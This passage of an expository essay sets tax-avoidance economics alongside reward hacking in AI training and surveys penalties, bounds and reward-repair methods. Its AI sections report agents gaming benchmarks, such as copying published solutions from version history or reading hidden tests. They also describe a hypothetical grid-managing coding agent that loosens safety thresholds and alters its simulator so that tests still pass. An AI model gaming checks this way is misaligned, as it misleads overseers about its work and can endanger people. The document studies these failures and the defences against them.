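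Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful runs on five sets of tasks to determine whether each agent had deliberately exploited the test. They counted copying the published solution from a project's version history as a deliberate exploit. When an agent passed despite putting its tests in the wrong file, they classed the pass as unearned but not as a deliberate exploit. This distinction matters for adversarial Goodhart, but it is hard to apply. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, deliberate exploits and other unearned passes, and agreed on 31.

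On one set of coding tasks, the share with confirmed exploitation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues warn that the agents' access to version histories and the internet may have differed, so the rates may reflect those differences as well as the models' tendencies.

Their repairs show the danger of closing only a known route. In one task, they blocked access to the solution in the version history, and the recorded exploit stopped working. But a copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. In another task, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different places, so Luo and colleagues cut off internet access entirely instead of blocking each address. Congress took the narrower approach with Knetsch's kind of annuity,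 and that left room for the gold scheme.

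## Why most taxpayers still pay: limits on exploitation in markets and in training

Congress's narrow reforms left many ways to avoid the income tax, yet it kept raising money. This puzzled Stiglitz, who had argued that in a perfect capital market an astute taxpayer could escape all tax on capital income, and perhaps on wages too.

In what Stiglitz calls a perfect market, trading costs nothing, people can borrow against collateral and sell short freely, and every security has a substitute with the same returns. He starts with how much a person would spend each year, which risks they would take and what they would leave to heirs if there were no tax. He then adds offsetting trades that remove the tax but leave these choices unchanged. The trades require no capital, and the tax has no effect on the economy.

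His fourth method, after the hedged share, the holding-period trade and the gold scheme, is the rollover, which depends most on a perfect market. An investor again buys a security and sells its twin short. The investor closes the losing side on December 31 and deducts the loss, then closes the winning side on January 1, so that the gain falls in the next tax year. The next December's loss must cancel both that gain and the new year's capital income. Someone with capital income of 100 a year needs a loss of 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 1,000 in the tenth. A perfect market would allow this, but a real broker would probably refuse at some point.

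Crowding doesn't explain why people pay tax. If one investor buys X and sells Y short while another does the reverse, their trades cancel out and prices need not move.

### Four explanations

Stiglitz considered four possible reasons why people still pay tax on capital income. He dismissed the first, that his proofs were wrong, by asking his audience to take his word for it. The other three were that he had ignored important details of the tax code, that capital markets were imperfect, and that taxpayers were less astute than he had assumed.

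The details Stiglitz had in mind were limits on deductions for losses and interest, and the rules against wash sales. A wash-sale rule stops an investor from selling shares for the tax loss and buying them straight back, but in a perfect market the investor can buy an equivalent security instead. To prevent this, the tax authority would have to prove that the investor considered the two holdings equivalent, which depends on private beliefs about future returns. He thought that trying to prove this would be a nightmare for the courts.

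In a real market, even the closest substitute for a stock is not identical to it. An investor who swaps one oil company's shares for another's will miss the gain if the first company strikes oil. The wash-sale rule therefore has some effect, because the investor must give up something to get the deduction. The size of that effect depends on how imperfect the market is.

Stiglitz also points out that people did not use all the interest deductions the law allowed. If legal limits were the main obstacle, astute taxpayers should have deducted the full amount.

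That leaves imperfect markets and imperfect astuteness. Stiglitz thinks both matter but finds them hard to separate. He doubts that ordinary trading costs are large enough to explain the puzzle, since wealthy people had recently faced tax rates of 50 or 70 percent. Imperfect information seems more important to him, because it can lead lenders to ration credit and make issuing new shares expensive for firms. He reaches this view largely by elimination, so we can't infer from it how much tax each obstacle protects.

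The same obstacles also do harm. In a perfect market, a higher corporate tax rate should not affect investment by a firm that can deduct true depreciation and interest. But a firm that can't borrow freely may invest less, because the tax takes cash it would have invested.

Frictions can also make tax avoidance more wasteful. In a perfect market, people would avoid tax through paper trades that cost nothing, so tax would only decide between options worth the same before tax. When those trades are not enough, people turn to real investments, such as property, whose income is easier to convert into capital gains. Choosing such an investment is a strict reversal if it is worth less than the alternative before tax but more after tax. Frictions may therefore reduce total avoidance while making a larger share of what remains hacking in the strict sense.

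### A ceiling on rebates

When investors face different tax rates, a market may have no stable price, because some of them want to trade without limit. *Tax Arbitrage, Existence of Equilibrium, and Bounded Tax Rebates* (Jones and Milne, 1992) solved this problem by including the government in the model. *Taxation and Transaction Costs in a General Equilibrium Asset Economy* (Jin and Milne, 2006) explains that investors in this model don't plan unlimited trades, because they know the government can't pay unlimited rebates.

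The earlier bond example shows how a ceiling works. An investor with a 40 percent tax rate borrows at 10 percent to buy tax-exempt bonds, while an investor with a 20 percent rate sells exempt bonds short to buy ordinary ones. If the first investor can save at most 4,000 a year through interest deductions, they can deduct at most 10,000 of interest, which is a year's interest on a loan of 100,000.

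The market now balances at an exempt yield of 8 percent. The second investor earns 8 percent after tax on ordinary bonds and pays 8 percent on the exempt ones, so they break even on any amount of trading. The first investor makes 2,000 on the first 100,000 but would lose 2 on every further 100, so they stop at 100,000.

The ceiling restores a price but doesn't end the arbitrage. The Treasury gives up 4,000 to the first investor and collects 2,000 from the second, so it still loses 2,000 a year. With a high enough ceiling, an investor could escape tax completely.

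Jin and Milne extend the result to many periods and add firms, brokers and trading costs. They call the government's budget a weak limit, because tax laws usually stop people much sooner. The United States, for example, applies a $3,000 limit to net capital losses. Their main proof excludes some tax rules with thresholds, which are common in real tax codes.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

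A hackable reward does no harm if training never reaches the policies that exploit it. A designer can restrict the agent to a finite list of policies, for which safe proxies exist, or limit how strongly training optimizes the proxy. Restricting the policies is like limiting a market to a few securities, and limiting optimization is like having a taxpayer who is not very astute. This comparison is an inference, because the research on these methods does not discuss tax avoidance.

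A third option is to penalize the agent for straying from a trusted policy. Developers often do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a separate model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. The usual penalty is the KL divergence. To calculate it, developers divide the agent's probability of giving each response by the original model's probability of giving it, take the logarithm, and average over the agent's responses.

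Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy. They recommend two changes. The first is to replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio of trained to base policy probabilities instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. Suppose the base policy takes a risky action 1 percent of the time and the trained policy takes it 10 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.14 and the χ² divergence is 0.8. If the base policy takes the action only once in a million times, KL rises to about 1.1 and χ² to about 10,000. The χ² penalty therefore discourages behaviour that the base policy almost never produces much more strongly than KL does.

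The second change is to compare visit counts instead of action probabilities. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing visit counts detects that drift. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and r the correlation between the two rewards. If we measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

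gain in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain because the bound falls below zero.

The table shows the median true reward in their tests, using the best penalty strength for each method. In the pandemic task, the agent set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political downsides. In the insulin task, the proxy rewarded cheap treatment. In the tomato task, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, which made every plant appear watered.

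| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

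The χ² penalty on visit counts beat the base policy in every task. It achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. These results are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best penalty strength required knowing the true reward.

### Weak points of the penalty

The guarantee covers only policies that do nothing outside what the base policy sometimes does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained with this method still sometimes did things the base policy never does. They blame insufficient training of the network that estimates the divergence. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

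They also developed a method that prepares the agent for the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Their bound is

gain in true reward ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the example with a proxy gain of 0.8, this raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.25 to 0.28. Algebraically, both bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one guarantees more improvement but doesn't establish that any additional policies are safe. In tests, the new method did better against worst-case rewards, but the designer still has to estimate the correlation.

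The KL penalty can fail even when a policy stays very close to the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy's error has a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL penalty and no gain in true reward. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The χ² divergence, by contrast, rises from about 100,000 in the first case to 100 million in the second.

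Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, and they note that training might not produce these policies anyway. A bounded reward would also prevent the failure. Like a ceiling on rebates, it limits how much an extreme plan can earn.

Keeping an agent close to its reference policy also limits what it can learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that a strong penalty for moving away from that policy caps performance when the policy is poor, while a weak penalty leaves room for exploits. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was making exploits rarer, but a stronger KL penalty removed that benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

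Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, partly because it slows training. They warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when a learned reward model or a judge model gives the score. Their alternative steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where they think exploits often occur. It did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, but they do not show that it avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong.

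Developers can also stop training early. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports better results from stopping when a detector found signs of hacking than from using a KL penalty.

### Catastrophe and constrained capability

An agent that fully understands its environment and maximizes a flawed reward most closely resembles Stiglitz's astute taxpayer in a perfect market. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, such an agent will cause a catastrophe unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

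The model covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns what each policy leads to and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values similar to those described earlier. V₀ is the best value we can expect from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the goal. V̄ is the best value we can expect if a highly capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to the goal, and it is usually far below V₀ and close to zero. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between the two.

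According to Theorem 1, an agent can stay above the threshold only if

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here, I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. Each outcome has an average probability, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins with the probabilities of heads shown, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an unrelated reward.

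A simple case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe or unsafe at random and has a 1 in 4 chance of being attainable. We can sort the outcomes randomly into four groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent will choose whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group is attainable, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe in most of the groups. That takes about D bits per group, or about 4D in total. If the chance is one in a billion, there are a billion groups, and the total is about a billion times D.

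Theorem 2 allows some generalization between outcomes by dividing them into known categories. Every outcome in a category has the same true reward, and the rewards for different categories are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a category.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Together, these changes create a serious risk of a major blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks once they are known, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

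### Testing the assumptions

The amount of information the reward needs depends on quantities that are hard to measure. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach even one terabyte with the same threshold, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

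Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption, but its bound depends on how broad the categories are. If one category is as broad as "the grid keeps running and little else changes", a capable agent can almost always reach it, so p is close to 1 and the bound in the example falls from half a gigabyte to about 4 bits.

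Marklund and colleagues argue that p could remain tiny, but they assume that all outcomes in a category are equally attainable in any given environment. This seems unlikely for broad categories, since an agent that can't achieve one version of a stable grid can often achieve another.

Both theorems also assume that what people want is independent of what is attainable. Human goals developed in the world people live in, so some connection seems likely.

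The designer in the model also cannot correct the reward after the agent starts to learn. Marklund and colleagues consider continued learning of people's preferences a promising remedy, though they haven't proved it would work. They also acknowledge that many current systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximize a reward when people use them. The theorems identify a real danger for powerful agents with fixed, outcome-based rewards, but they do not prove that every such reward would lead to catastrophe.

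Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) shows how limiting capability can help. The agent starts from a random choice among the policies that look best without any knowledge of the environment or goal. It then maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means stronger optimization. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and λ makes the agent do better than V₀. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

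Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good at first, but 499 are worth 0.6, 500 are worth 0.4, and one is an exploit worth nothing. Their proxy scores are 1, 0 and 3 respectively. A random choice is worth about 0.50 on average. With λ at 1, the agent usually chooses a good policy and the average rises to 0.54. With λ at 4, it chooses the exploit 85 percent of the time and the average falls to 0.09.

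The theorem does not provide a method for finding a suitable λ or an estimate of how large the improvement will be. A designer who can't observe the true reward may not notice when the optimization has become too strong.

### Who controls the limits

Market frictions protect less revenue as taxpayers become better at avoiding tax. The gold scheme earns 30 before costs, so it is worthwhile only if costs are below 30. Cheaper trading, easier credit and better tax advice make more schemes worthwhile. Language models that can find loopholes in written rules might make such advice much cheaper.

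Training limits can weaken in a similar way. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe a judge model that is accurate on typical answers but overrates a few bad ones that the original model rarely gives. Suppose bad answers make up 0.1 percent of the original model's output and the judge scores them 1 point higher than good ones. The ideal trained model under a KL penalty then gives bad answers 13 percent of the time at optimization strength 5 and 96 percent of the time at strength 10. Checking the judge on a thousand answers from the original model would turn up only about one bad answer.

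A fixed ceiling is a more reliable limit. In the bond example, interest deductions save even a clever investor at most 4,000 a year, although he or she may find another way to avoid tax.

The main difference is that trainers have more control over the limits than governments do. A trainer can choose the penalty, measure how far the agent has moved from the trusted policy, and stop the run. A government can cap deductions, but it mostly inherits trading costs, scarce credit and taxpayers' limited knowledge. It also has good reasons to reduce these frictions, since they hinder useful investment as well as tax avoidance.

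Keeping an agent close to trusted policies is most limiting when nobody yet knows how to do the task. Marklund and colleagues point out that outcome-based rewards let a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. No trusted policy can already do this, so an agent that stays close to existing ones may never find the cure.

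## Repair at the root: taxing gains as they accrue and repairing the reward

A root-level fix changes the flawed measure, which removes the benefit of a whole class of exploits, while limits on trading or training leave the measure in place. For deferral, the most direct fix is an accrual tax, which taxes each year's rise in an asset's value whether or not the owner sells.

Suppose shares bought for 100 grow by 10 percent a year for 20 years and the tax rate is 40 percent. If the owner pays tax only on sale, the shares reach 673, the tax is 229 and the owner keeps 444. Under an accrual tax, the investment grows by only 6 percent a year after tax and ends at 321, so deferring the tax is worth 123 to the owner. An accrual tax also defeats the schemes that pair a security with a short sale of a matching one. It counts both positions every year, so the gain on one cancels the loss on the other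 and leaves nothing to deduct.

The main obstacles to taxing gains as they accrue are valuation and cash. Yearly gains add up to the sale price minus the purchase price, so a valuation mistake eventually corrects itself, but it can postpone tax until then. If an asset bought for 100 rises to 200 and the tax office values it at 150, an owner taxed at 40% pays 20 now instead of 40. The owner pays the other 20 after a better valuation or a sale.

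A founder whose stake in a private firm rises from 1 million to 6 million owes 2 million in tax without having sold anything to raise the cash. If the stake then falls back to 1 million, the founder has paid tax on a gain that no longer exists, unless the government refunds the tax.

### The Dutch plan

The Netherlands came close to adopting an accrual tax and is now backing away from it. Its tax on savings and investments, known as box 3, assumed a fictional rate of return, so investors owed tax even in years when they lost money. According to *The box 3 tax changes* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this method conflicted with European human rights law.

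The government then drafted a bill to tax actual returns from 2028, mostly as they accrued, with exceptions for real estate and start-ups. The lower house approved it earlier in 2026. The Senate postponed its vote amid speculation that two coalition parties would oppose the bill, as Darroch (2026) reports in *Setback for asset tax plan as BBB threatens to force Senate vote*.

In September the coalition proposed taxing gains only on sale. The finance ministry estimated that this would cost around €15 billion up to 2035, because owners can delay paying. Some of that money should arrive after 2035, so part of the estimate is delayed revenue rather than a permanent loss.

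The revised plan moves shares and other financial instruments to the new basis first and leaves a limited set of assets under yearly taxation until 2030. The Raad van State's *Advies over de Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026), an opinion from the council that reviews Dutch bills, found no clear justification for the temporary difference. It estimated the extra work at 252 full-time staff and about €31 million, and advised the government to withdraw the bill and switch everything at once in 2030.

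The lower house passed the revised plan anyway on November 12, with support from enough parties to make a Senate majority likely, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026). The start has slipped to 2029. The tax authority told senators at a hearing on November 24 that this date was realistic if it could resolve the problems that tax advisers and banks had raised, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026). It would have to build two systems and convert both in 2030.

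Running the two systems side by side could also create a new base mismatch. Suppose an investor holds one asset taxed as its value changes and another taxed only on sale, and their prices move in opposite directions. If the asset taxed on sale gains 100 and the other loses 100, the investor deducts the loss now and postpones tax on the gain. If the prices move the other way, the investor sells the losing asset, and the loss cancels the taxable gain. This example is not in the Dutch documents, and whether it would work depends on which assets stay under each system and how the law limits losses.

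### Charging for delay at the time of sale

In *Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation* (1991), the economist Alan Auerbach proposed a tax that needs no yearly valuations and still removes the gain from delay. The owner pays only on sale, but the bill grows with the holding period. In yearly steps, an owner who sells for A after n years keeps

A × ((1 + i(1 − t)) / (1 + i))ⁿ

where i is the interest rate and t the tax rate.

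An asset that costs 100 and grows at the interest rate of 10 percent sells for 121 after two years. At a 40 percent tax rate, the owner keeps 121 × (1.06/1.10)², or 112.36, and pays 8.64. An ordinary tax on the gain of 21 would be 8.40. The extra 0.24 is one year's interest, after tax, on the 4 that an accrual tax would have collected at the end of the first year. Paying the accrual tax each year would also have left the owner with 112.36.

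Another year multiplies the owner's share by 1.06/1.10 whether the owner keeps the asset or sells it and buys another, whatever either asset earns. The tax therefore cannot change which of the two is better. In the earlier example, an investor could hold a share worth 200 that would earn 7 percent or switch to an investment that would earn 8. If the tax rate is 20 percent, the interest rate is 8 percent, the investor has held the share for five years, and death counts as a sale, switching leaves 197.50 after a year and holding leaves 195.67. Switching is therefore better after tax, as it is before tax.

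The formula implies that the tax also passes the portfolio test when investors borrow. Someone who borrows 100 at 10 percent for a year to buy an asset returning 12 percent makes 2 before tax. At a 40 percent tax rate, the investor keeps 107.93 from the sale and the loan costs 106 after the interest deduction, for a profit of 1.93. If the asset returns 9 percent, the investor loses 1 before tax and 0.96 after it. The tax leaves every one-year plan with the same fraction of its pre-tax value. With interest at 3.5 percent, Knetsch would have lost about 97 cents a year on each $100 he borrowed, even at his tax rate of about 80 percent.

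The weakness is that the formula omits the purchase price. Two people who each sell for 300 after ten years pay the same tax, even if one paid 100 for the asset and the other paid 400. The tax treats both as if they had earned the ordinary rate of interest. It is neutral for people deciding what to buy, but many voters would object to a tax that charges someone who lost money. It also uses one interest rate for everybody, so an owner who would have to borrow at a higher rate still gains from delay.

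### The American reform of 1986

The U.S. Tax Reform Act of 1986 targeted several exploits at once, including tax shelters, which were investments that produced paper losses people could deduct from their salaries and other income. The law cut the top tax rate from 50 to 28 percent, ended the lower tax rate on long-term capital gains, repealed a credit for buying equipment and spread the deductions for buildings over more years. It also introduced passive loss rules, which let people deduct losses from a business they didn't help run only against income of the same kind.

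Sales of limited partnerships, the usual vehicle for shelters, fell from $13.1 billion in 1986 to $2.6 billion in 1992. Many observers attributed the drop to the passive loss rules. In *Tax Shelters and Passive Losses after the Tax Reform Act of 1986*, Samwick (1996) tested this explanation by calculating the return on typical shelters as each part of the reform took effect.

In the main example, an investor buys a $100,000 building with $25,000 down and a 12 percent mortgage, and sells it after five years. The table shows the yearly return on the investor's money at two rates of growth in the building's value. The after-tax figures for the building are Samwick's. The "before tax" column and the lending row follow from the same assumptions.

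| | Before tax | Old law | New law without passive loss rules | New law in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building grows 8% a year | 17.2% | 21.9% | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| Building grows 4% a year | 5.1% | 12.3% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Lending at 12% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The old law raised the return on both buildings above what they would have earned without tax. It also reversed the ranking of the slow-growing building and lending, as the building earned less than lending before tax but about twice as much after tax. The new rates, slower deductions and full tax on gains removed that reversal, and the passive loss rules then lowered returns by less than half a percentage point.

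The share of the drop in returns attributed to each tax change depends on the order of the changes. In Samwick's example of a partnership that borrows to buy and lease out equipment, the return under the old law was 14.4 percent. Repealing the equipment credit alone would have cut it to 6.8 percent, and the passive loss rules alone would have cut it to 7.5 percent. The passive loss rules could therefore have caused much of this drop if Congress had adopted them first. Samwick's narrower conclusion that they were largely unnecessary once the other changes were in place still holds. It rests on worked examples, since the sales figures can't separate the causes.

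The passive loss rules did more against shelters that inflated prices. A seller could charge $10,000 in cash plus a $30,000 note that nobody expected the buyer to pay, and the buyer would claim deductions on $40,000. Under the old law, this raised the return on leased equipment bought without other borrowing from 8.2 to 43.1 percent. Under the new law without the passive loss rules, it would still have raised the return from 7.2 to 12.1 percent. With the rules, the return was 6.8 percent whether or not the price was inflated.

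Samwick credits the legal scholar Theodore Sims with a more precise remedy, disallowing deductions on the part of the price that the seller lends to the buyer. Congress also took a step toward Auerbach's idea in 1987, when it made such sellers pay interest on their postponed tax.

The reform also weakened arbitrage between people with different tax rates. Under the old law, the fast-growing building returned more to an investor in the 50 percent bracket than to one in the 32 percent bracket, but under the new law higher-taxed investors earned less. By 1993, however, Congress had widened the gap between rates again by raising the top rate on ordinary income to 39.6 percent while capping the rate on long-term gains at 28 percent. This restored some of the reward for converting ordinary income into gains.

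### Keeping losses in their own basket

The passive loss rules of 1986 are an example of basketing, which lets people deduct a loss only from income of the same type. Under basketing, someone who earns $100,000 from a business and pays $20,000 of interest on an investment loan, but has no investment income, is taxed on the full $100,000. The 1986 rules exempted most corporations, and in the 1990s promoters sold corporations new tax shelters. *A Tisket, A Tasket* (Lederman, 2011) proposes extending basketing to corporations and argues that many of those shelters would not have worked if corporations could deduct investment losses only from investment income.

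Lederman acknowledges that this departs from Haig-Simons income, which would allow every business and investment loss in full. A basket limits how a mismeasured loss can be used but does not measure income any better, so it is closer to the ceiling on rebates than to a corrected tax base.

It can also create reversals. Suppose a venture has an equal chance of gaining 100 or losing 80, for an average gain of 10. If a 40 percent tax applies to the gain and the investor has no other income in the basket for the loss to offset, the average result after tax is a loss of 10, so the investor turns down a venture that is profitable on average before tax. Lederman considers the objections that baskets block real losses, miss some shelters and add complexity, and replies that multinational companies already sort their income this way for other rules.

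Taxpayers also look for income that their restricted losses can offset. By 1990 the passive loss rules disallowed 90 percent of excess losses on older investments, but only 42 percent of all reported passive losses. Samwick infers that investors had matched many losses with passive income. Investments that produced such income became valuable and became known as PIGs, for passive-income generators.

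### Paying for progress

Reward designers also face a timing problem. An agent that earns a reward only at the end may take very long to learn, so designers often add bonuses for progress, which the agent can exploit. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell describe an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it earned a bonus for moving toward its goal but lost nothing for moving away.

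Their solution, called potential-based shaping, starts by giving every state s an assessed value Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it reaches a state with a higher assessment and pays when it falls back. Over two steps, the discounted bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

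The middle state's potential cancels. Each further step cancels another potential in the same way, so after T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, which makes the new reward equivalent to the old one in the sense used earlier. This also holds for tasks that never end, because discounting takes the last term to zero as long as potentials are bounded.

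Suppose the start of a course has potential 0, the halfway point has potential 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching halfway earns 9. Going back on the next step brings a penalty of 10, which discounts to 9, so the loop earns nothing. If the agent instead received a plain bonus of 9 for each arrival and no penalty for leaving, going back and forth forever would be worth about 47.

When an agent ends the episode at the halfway point, the designer must subtract its 9 in the same way. Without this final subtraction, the agent can gain extra reward by stopping wherever the potential is high. The omission resembles the reset of an asset's basis at death, which leaves the final gain untaxed. Where the task continues after a time limit, the correction by Pardo and colleagues has the same effect as this subtraction, because a correct estimate of future return under the shaped reward already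 subtracts the current potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment or the base reward, only bonuses of this form are certain to leave the best policies unchanged.

An accrual tax uses the same arithmetic as potential-based reward shaping, though the connection is an inference. In both, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value minus the first. Under the tax, this total differs between plans because the government wants to collect more from people who gain more. Shaping adds the same total to every plan and raises no revenue.

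Errors in the assessed values are harmless in shaping because the discount factor acts as interest on each payment. A tax could work similarly if yearly payments were treated as deposits that earn interest toward the retrospective bill. The owner in Auerbach's example owed 8.64 after two years. If the owner had paid 10 after the first year because of a bad valuation, the deposit would have grown to 10.60 at the after-tax interest rate. The government would return 1.96, and the mistake would cost the owner nothing, apart from any difficulty raising the cash.

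Shaping is safe because it leaves every ranking unchanged, including the bad ones, so it cannot correct a wrong base reward. A cleaning robot that gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen will still neglect it, however carefully the designer assesses its progress. If the race boat's designers had rewarded it for finishing and used potentials to encourage progress along the course, circling would have earned nothing extra. Adding potentials to the game's own score would have left circling the lagoon as rewarding as before.

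### Learning a correction from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method for correcting the base reward itself. The method trains an agent on the designer's proxy reward, then asks people to choose between pairs of runs, one from that agent and one from a reference policy. It learns a correction to add to the proxy so that the total agrees with their choices, trains a new agent on the corrected reward, and repeats.

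The method assumes that the chance a person prefers one run to another depends on the gap between the runs' scores. If the proxy gives an exploit 10 and an ordinary run 6, the model predicts that people will choose the ordinary run less than 2 percent of the time. If people do choose it, the method is biased towards lowering the exploit's score rather than raising the ordinary run's. Cutting the exploit's score to 5 raises the predicted chance of that choice to 73 percent. The method is also biased towards leaving the proxy unchanged where it already matches people's choices. Without these biases, the repaired reward sometimes scored the reference policy's mistakes too highly.

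The tests covered four of the tasks described earlier: traffic, pandemic rules, insulin and tomatoes. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four tasks. After two corrections, it was well ahead in all but traffic, where it tied with one alternative. The trained agents also did better than the reference policies. Even with a random reference policy, the method matched or beat the alternatives.

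The comparisons came from a simulation with access to the true reward, because collecting enough from experts would have cost too much. Each result averages only three training runs. The proof that the repaired agent does at least as well as the reference policy assumes error-free judgments of a different kind from those in the experiments, which were noisy and based on total reward.

Longer training on the finished reward gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually worse results in the insulin task, which suggests that the repaired reward still contained reversals. The method changes the measure, as a root fix does, but it relies on exploits that agents have already discovered to find errors. Its correction may generalize to similar behaviour, but by the theorem on unhackable rewards, removing every reversal over all policies would require the repaired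 reward to be equivalent to the true one. A few local corrections are unlikely to achieve that, so the method is better described as an efficient way to patch.

### More tools and more to check

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that patching cannot keep up. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

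1. Good work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of all pairs of tools, because the agent has to combine them correctly.

The first four lead the agent to neglect whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. Suppose two dimensions matter equally and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, an even split gives a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true goal, it spends 80 units on the first and 20 on the second. The distortion is certain in this model, but here it lowers total quality by only 5 percent, to 13.4.

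The fifth axiom concerns how the number of dimensions grows as tools are added. If half of all pairs of tools interact, 10 tools create about 33 dimensions, 100 create 2,575 and 1,000 create about 250,000. A developer who writes five checks for each tool could cover every dimension with 10 tools, but only 19 percent with 100 and 2 percent with 1,000. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

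The second axiom is a stronger assumption than it looks. A score that adds up the three rooms in the cleaning example is a single number, so it has fewer dimensions than the work. Yet if it weights the rooms as the owner does, it equals the true reward and distorts nothing. Having fewer dimensions is therefore not enough for the proof, which also needs the evaluation to give some dimensions no weight. Wang and Huang reject a single overall score because, they argue, it compresses too much information, but an agent needs only a score that rises when the work gets better, though such a score is hard to build in practice.

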